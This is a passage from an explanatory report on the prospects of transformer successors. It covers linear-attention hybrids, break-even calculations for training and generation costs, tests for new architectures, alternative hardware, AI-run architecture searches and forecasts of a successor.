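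The evidence from other developers is more mixed. Before K3, Moonshot trained a smaller model called Kimi Linear and reported that it beat a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. SemiAnalysis notes that those experiments also led to the 3:1 ratio. For K3 itself, Moonshot reports only a combined improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over K2. That figure also reflects new connections between layers, a different arrangement of experts and better data, so it doesn't show how much the linear layers contributed. When Alibaba introduced the design in Qwen3-Next, it reported that a 3:1 mixture did better than either kind of layer alone. Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA found that their 8-billion-parameter hybrid beat the matching transformer by an average of 2.65 points over 12 standard tasks. DeepSeek compares V4.1-Flash mainly with its own earlier models, which differ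 in size and training data as well as in attention.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax's early 2025 model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined linear attention with full attention. The company switched to full attention in all 62 layers of M2 in October 2025, then to sparse attention for M3 in 2026.

The company explained the choice for M2 in a blog post and later in the report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). On the benchmarks of the time, including MMLU and LongBench, the linear hybrid had looked as good as full attention. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. MiniMax developed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but could not be sure that the tests would still predict real performance in bigger models. MiniMax did not publish scores for this comparison.

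It did publish scores for a different hybrid, in which some layers used sliding-window attention and so saw only nearby tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into English from a language explained in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

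Short tests did not reveal the damage. But MiniMax made these hybrids by converting a model already trained with full attention. MiniMax reports that many of the attention heads that find and copy earlier text form early in training, and that further training can hardly shift their function to other layers. The results therefore do not show that a hybrid trained from the start would fail.

MiniMax's other reasons were about tools. Much of the existing code for linear attention was limited by memory speed even during training, which left the GPU's arithmetic units idle. Storing the recurrent state in low precision caused errors, and there was no good support for prefix caching or for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. MiniMax expected engineers to solve these problems. Less than a year later, Moonshot did so for prefix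 caching, contributing an implementation for its linear layers to vLLM when it released K3.

M2 provides evidence for both sides. The weaker reasoning was a fault of the hybrid and would remain on any chip. Hooker's argument implies that a newcomer would lack tools, as the hybrid did. MiniMax also wrote that all the interest in efficient attention is about saving computation. It asked whether anyone would bother with linear attention if computation were unlimited, which implies that it regarded full attention as the better model and the alternatives as substitutes that need less computation.

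### What closed models use

Nobody outside the companies that build the strongest models knows their architectures in detail. LLM Switchboard's online guide *Model architectures* lists only what developers have disclosed about proprietary models and marks the rest as undisclosed. OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, gpt-oss, alternates full attention with sliding-window attention, but OpenAI's closed models may differ. Google has described Gemini 2.5 as a transformer without explaining how its attention works. Closed models could contain recurrent layers, so the claim that transformers dominate at the frontier is partly an assumption.

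### Why adoption is weak evidence

Open-weight developers copy one another, so their choices are not independent. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes how Moonshot started from DeepSeek's architecture when it built Kimi K2. Negative results spread in the same way. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025) wrote that when a major laboratory announces that an approach failed at scale, the first instinct is to listen. Scholak's team was working on hybrids when MiniMax explained its choice for M2. Moonshot published favorable results for Kimi Linear the same week, so a developer who followed MiniMax's report would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who followed Moonshot's.

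Caution also favors the established design, even when a new one is probably better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run with a standard transformer costs $100 million and a new design would cut this to $80 million. But there is a one-in-five chance that a hidden flaw forces the company to start again with the transformer. The expected cost is

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (80 + 100) = 100 million dollars

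The expected saving is zero, and the company also risks a long delay. Smaller trial runs reduce the danger, but MiniMax found that some flaws appear only at large scale.

Switching to sparse attention is much less risky than some other changes because a company can do it without discarding an expensive model. Lai and colleagues also took a full-attention model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, switched it to sparse attention and trained it on another 400 billion. After further training on long texts, it scored 72.12 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.00 for full attention. Lai and colleagues write that they chose this approach partly to reuse existing software and hardware as far as possible. A design that can't reuse a transformer's weights or the code that runs them has to offer a larger improvement to be worth the switch.

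These habits slow change but have not stopped it. Open models still looked much like GPT-2 after seven years, as Raschka remarks in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, but linear layers spread through several model families within about a year of Qwen3-Next. Specialized code is also getting easier to write. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's GPU kernel optimization, including, in the company's tests, kernels for its own linear layers.

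## What an architecture would have to show to replace the transformer

Better GPU code makes a new design run faster, but it doesn't change how much the design learns from each operation. A short calculation shows how far speed and learning per operation can make up for each other.

### The break-even gain

On the same chips, the time a training run takes is proportional to the number of operations divided by the utilization. For a candidate and a transformer that reach the same loss, this gives

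training-time advantage = G × (candidate's utilization ÷ transformer's utilization)

where G is the compute-equivalent gain, the transformer's operations divided by the candidate's. Suppose a candidate needs 1.5 times less arithmetic but runs at 15 percent utilization, while the transformer runs at 45 percent. The advantage is 1.5 × 15/45 = 0.5, so the candidate takes twice as long to train. It would need a gain of 45/15 = 3 to break even. With its gain of 1.5, it would break even if programmers doubled its utilization to 30 percent.

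The gain G can change with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of computation instead of a single number. A company needs to know the gain at the budget it plans to spend. In Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale tests, most single improvements to the transformer gave a gain of less than 2. A new design with a gain of that size would lose its whole advantage if its utilization were half the transformer's.

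### Adding the cost of generation

A company trains a model once but pays for generation every time someone uses it:

total cost = training cost + tokens generated × cost per token

Suppose, with invented prices, that the transformer costs $100 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run. The candidate costs $200 million to train, because training takes twice as long, but only $0.50 per million tokens to run.

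| Tokens generated | Transformer, total | Candidate, total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion | $150 million | $225 million |
| 200 trillion | $300 million | $300 million |
| 1,000 trillion | $1,100 million | $700 million |

The ranking therefore reverses above 200 trillion tokens, when a saving of $0.50 per million tokens has recovered the extra $100 million. The saving depends on context length, since recurrence saves little on short texts.

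High generation costs can also keep a good model off the market. According to *AI in 2025*, models with around 4 trillion parameters weren't worth serving that year, more because of generation costs and the available hardware than because of poor quality.

### Five tests for a candidate

A new architecture would first have to show that its advantage persists across several model sizes, because few companies can afford to compare designs at full scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including MLP-Mixers and several variants of the transformer, and found that the best one could change with scale. More recently, in experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention beat the transformer at six sizes from 60 to 760 million parameters but lost at 1 billion.

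Short training runs can also hide real differences. Allen-Zhu found that most differences between carefully tuned designs disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic research. They became measurable at one to two trillion tokens. A single run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens cost roughly $100,000, so few academic groups can repeat such comparisons.

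A candidate also has to beat a well-tuned transformer. Allen-Zhu's plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher on ten benchmarks than one NVIDIA had trained on the same data with the same budget. Many new architectures gain less than that over their baselines. Gains from separate improvements can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several of the changes between an LSTM and a modern transformer. Their separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes together gave a factor of 7.9. A design that beats a plain transformer by a factor of 1.5 may therefore add less to one that already has other improvements.

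Long-context recall needs its own test because average loss barely reflects it. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fitted scaling curves for seven architectures and compared the curves' predictions for 480-million-parameter models. The hybrids' predicted loss was almost the same as that of full attention at every amount of training. On a separate measure of long-context prediction, the designs differed widely after little training, but the gaps shrank with more. A short trial could therefore lead a company to reject a hybrid that would have caught up.

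Some abilities are hard to compare even in large trials. Allen-Zhu gave models three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year without letting them write out any steps. No linear RNN reliably beat the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three years. The transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 percent, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 unrelated tokens separated the facts.

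An architecture would also have to train efficiently across thousands of chips. Utilization measured on eight GPUs can't establish this, because a small amount of sequential work limits the speedup much more severely on a large cluster. Suppose 1 percent of the work in each training step can't be divided among chips. By Amdahl's law, 1,000 chips then run the step 91 times as fast as one chip, and 10,000 chips run it only 99 times as fast.

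The last test is whether the architecture responds well to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. *AI in 2025* reports that the largest pretraining runs of the time produced models that did worse than smaller ones with better post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. A modest lead after pretraining may therefore matter little if an architecture responds less well to post-training. Allen-Zhu adds that post-training tends to sharpen skills a model already has, so weak recall after pretraining could be hard to fix.

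Reinforcement learning could also favor a design that generates quickly. Suppose a transformer spends 80 percent of a reinforcement learning run on generation. A candidate that halves the generation time but doubles the remaining 20 percent would finish in 40 + 40 = 80 percent of the transformer's time, even though it is slower at ordinary training.

### A better learner on today's chips

Among designs that run well on existing GPUs, the hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet is the candidate with the best controlled evidence. In its largest controlled test, Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters, on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. Both models use full attention in a quarter of their layers. In the rest, Olmo 3 uses attention over nearby tokens and Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet.

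Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35 percent fewer tokens, a gain of 1/0.65, or about 1.5. It reached the same MMLU score with 49 percent fewer, a gain of about 2. In early benchmarks it also trained slightly faster than Olmo 3, so it needed a gain of only about 1 to break even. The candidate in the worked example had the same gain on loss but failed because of low utilization, a problem Olmo Hybrid does not have.

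It also did well on long texts, scoring 76.9 percent on RULER at 64,000 tokens against 70.9 for Olmo 3 when both used the same method to extend their context. With another method, it scored 85.0. At 4,000 tokens it was slightly behind Olmo 3, with 92.8 against 95.8. Its post-training used worked examples and preferences between pairs of answers, but no reinforcement learning, so how well it would do with reinforcement learning is still untested.

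Merrill and colleagues project that the factor by which the hybrid reduces the tokens needed will grow from 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. The projection is based on models with at most 1 billion parameters, and the uncertainty is large. For a budget of 10²² operations, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. Companies have released much larger hybrids, such as Kimi K3, but without matching transformers.

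One possible reason for the hybrid's gain is greater expressive power. Olmo Hybrid's version of Gated DeltaNet multiplies the old state by a matrix proportional to

I − 2βkkᵀ

where k is a key of length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β close to 1, this matrix exchanges two entries of the state, which is the operation needed to track the swapped cups. The original version has no factor of 2. With the same key, it replaces both entries with their average, so the network can no longer tell which was which.

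Merrill and colleagues offer a theory of why this would improve ordinary language modeling. They treat text as a mixture of many small tasks. An architecture that can express a task exactly needs fewer examples, and perhaps fewer parameters, than one that has to approximate the task with a large lookup table. But their experiments don't clearly support this. At 1 billion parameters, hybrids with and without the factor of 2 scored 0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte, so the ability to swap entries gave no visible benefit. Gated DeltaNet may learn better for some other reason, such as more stable training.

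A modified transformer offers a similar gain with less change. Allen-Zhu added short convolutions, called Canon layers, to a transformer and applied its position encoding to only a quarter of each attention head. At 8 billion parameters, this version matched the plain transformer's best MMLU score with about 30 percent fewer tokens. The convolutions lengthen each training step by 2.1 to 3.3 percent, so training to that score is about 1.4 times as fast overall. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the best run without them. Two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, have since adopted similar convolutions.

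### Different chips

A comparison across different chips must use useful operations per dollar instead of utilization, because chips vary in both peak speed and price. A design that loses to the transformer on GPUs could therefore beat it on new hardware, even if the design doesn't improve.

*Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, an essay on Gwern's website, considers what would happen if the best training method became highly sequential, perhaps because of an RNN with no parallel training mode or a method that learns best from one example at a time. A few dozen or a hundred GPUs might then do all the useful work while the rest of a huge data center sat idle. In the essay's example, a specialized chip completes a training step in 1 millisecond and a GPU takes 50, so a run that lasts half a year on the chip would take 25 years on the GPU. The essay puts the probability of such a shift below 25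 percent.

The essay's preferred candidate is Cerebras, which makes very large single chips. Cerebras's marketing material describes a linear equation solver that took 28 microseconds per iteration on its chip and about 2,000 on a cluster of ordinary processors, making the chip about 70 times as fast. The largest language model in the essay's figures, Llama 3.1 70B, ran about 20 times as fast on Cerebras hardware as on H100s. That test involved generating text with an ordinary transformer, so it provides little evidence about training a sequential network.

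A more radical candidate is the Z1, a chip built from very low-power circuits that behave randomly. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduces the first language models for the chip, which are modified transformers. Each circuit connects to only 16 others, so the models use sparse connections, 4-bit weights and a local form of attention in place of the usual one. Extropic estimates that generating text this way is more than 100 times as energy-efficient as on an H100. The estimate covers a system in which another chip handles the operations that the Z1 can't, and it doesn't apply to training.

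### Faster algorithms for sequential learners

A new algorithm can make a slow network competitive without new chips, as DeltaNet's thirtyfold speedup showed. The main candidates among nonlinear RNNs are M²RNN and Apple's ParaRNN, and the largest published models of each have 7 billion parameters. At that size, each training step of ParaRNN's LSTM variant took 38 percent longer than the transformer's, so the LSTM would have to reach the same loss with about 28 percent fewer tokens to match the transformer's training time. M²RNN trained at about 37 percent of the transformer's speed and would need about 63 percent fewer tokens. It would probably need an even larger reduction on thousands of chips, since it still processes tokens in order.

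Using the sequential layer sparingly slows training much less. Replacing one layer of a hybrid with M²RNN slowed training by at most 6 percent, so reducing the number of training tokens by a factor of only about 1.06 would make up for the slowdown. A nonlinear RNN is therefore more likely to succeed soon as a small part of a hybrid than as a full replacement for attention.

### Architecture search by AI systems

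AI systems can now propose architectures, write the code and test the results. One such system, ASI-Arch, described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ran 1,773 experiments on variants of linear attention, each with a 20-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens. The system judged 1,350 of these models better than DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of the 1,350 at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the best existing designs in their comparison. They also tested five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

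The best of the five averaged 52.0 percent on 14 tests, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for Mamba-2. This is weak evidence of better abilities, because one test of yes-or-no questions was enough to account for most of the 0.6 points by which Gated DeltaNet trailed DeltaNet in the same comparison. The drop in WikiText perplexity from 17.00 to 15.77 is more convincing. On six benchmarks not used in the search, the five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of only 0.3 points. ASI-Arch stopped a training run for slowness only if it took more than twice as long as the baseline. A design just inside that limit would need a gain of nearly 2 to make up for the extra time.

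*Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) reports a search of similar size. Its system, Genesys, produced 1,062 new architectures with 14 to 350 million parameters. Some beat GPT and Mamba-2 models on common tasks, but the researchers lacked the resources to test models with a billion parameters. They also found it hard to include hardware-specific improvements such as FlashAttention, so the search couldn't properly optimize utilization, the other factor in the break-even calculation.

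*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer search with much stronger agents. The agents were 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra given different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. They kept private notes, shared their results and had 80 attempts, 63 of which led to a trained model. Each candidate had 150 million parameters, and its training step could take at most 1.2 times as long as the starting design's, Gated DeltaNet-2.

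The best result, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector to the usual matrix memory. The vector stores information useful for every query, while the matrix stores information for specific queries. When the network mispredicts a value, it corrects the vector first and then uses the matrix to fit the remaining error. One agent had tried the opposite order, which improved perplexity but harmed retrieval. Another agent used that result to find the better order.

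Liu and colleagues then trained the design with 1.3 billion parameters on about 87 billion tokens. It had a WikiText perplexity of 15.74, compared with 16.05 for Gated DeltaNet-2, and was ahead in every category they tested. But its lead on artificial retrieval tests shrank from 4.0 points at the smaller size to 0.4. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, training it took nearly 400 times less computation than training Olmo Hybrid. The comparison also included no transformer. Liu and colleagues have shown that agents can improve linear attention, but not that the resulting design can replace the transformer.

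The search also needs a good goal. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only language-modeling loss, the winning design was better at predicting the last words of LAMBADA passages but worse at retrieval and common-sense questions. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, found that language models reach strong designs quickly but soon stop improving, and that a conventional search over variations of their designs then brings further gains. Stronger agents may delay that plateau, but they will still need large training runs to find out which improvements persist at scale, and those runs take as much compute whether a person or an AI system proposed the design.

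### Forecasts of a successor

*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a personal blog post, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as betting that another architecture will improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to ifeng's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). In August, 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reported that two former research leaders from OpenAI and Google were starting to develop a next-generation architecture. These moves show that experienced people think the search is worthwhile, but not that any of them has found a successor.

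To fulfil Altman's prediction, an architecture would need a very large gain over the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. Olmo Hybrid's gain over a transformer is between 1.5-fold and 2-fold.

A more specific forecast has already failed. In mid-2025 the pseudonymous writer Testingthewaters, in *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, gave about a 75 percent chance that a small model of a new kind would match GPT-4's language ability before 1 February 2026. The model would have at most a tenth of GPT-4's parameters and would not build on a pretrained transformer. The evidence included the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters that did well on ARC-AGI puzzles. Critics replied that it had shown no ability with language, and one compared it to AlphaZero, which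 mastered Go with a similarly small network. At the start of January 2026, a month before the deadline, the forecast review *2025 in AI predictions* marked the prediction false. There is no sign that such a model appeared before the deadline.

The opposite forecast, that progress will come from modified transformers, has been more accurate so far. The Manifold prediction market *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* stood at 97 percent near its close. Its rules favored the transformer. A successor had to differ from the transformer at least as much as the transformer differs from an RNN, and a result too close to call counted as a win for the transformer.

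Two similar forecasting questions will be settled in January 2027. In a Metaculus question from 2024, 19 forecasters together give transformers a 98 percent chance of still leading on most language benchmarks on 1 January. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which is based on a bet between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, shows 64 percent for a nearly identical proposition. The Manifold wording, "a Transformer-like model", should if anything be easier to satisfy, so the 34-point gap is a reason not to treat either figure as precise.

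Hybrids make such bets hard to judge. Kimi K3 relies mostly on linear recurrence to connect tokens but is still recognizable as a modified transformer. If developers reduce the share of attention a little with each generation, models could come to rely mainly on recurrence without any single one counting as the transformer's successor.
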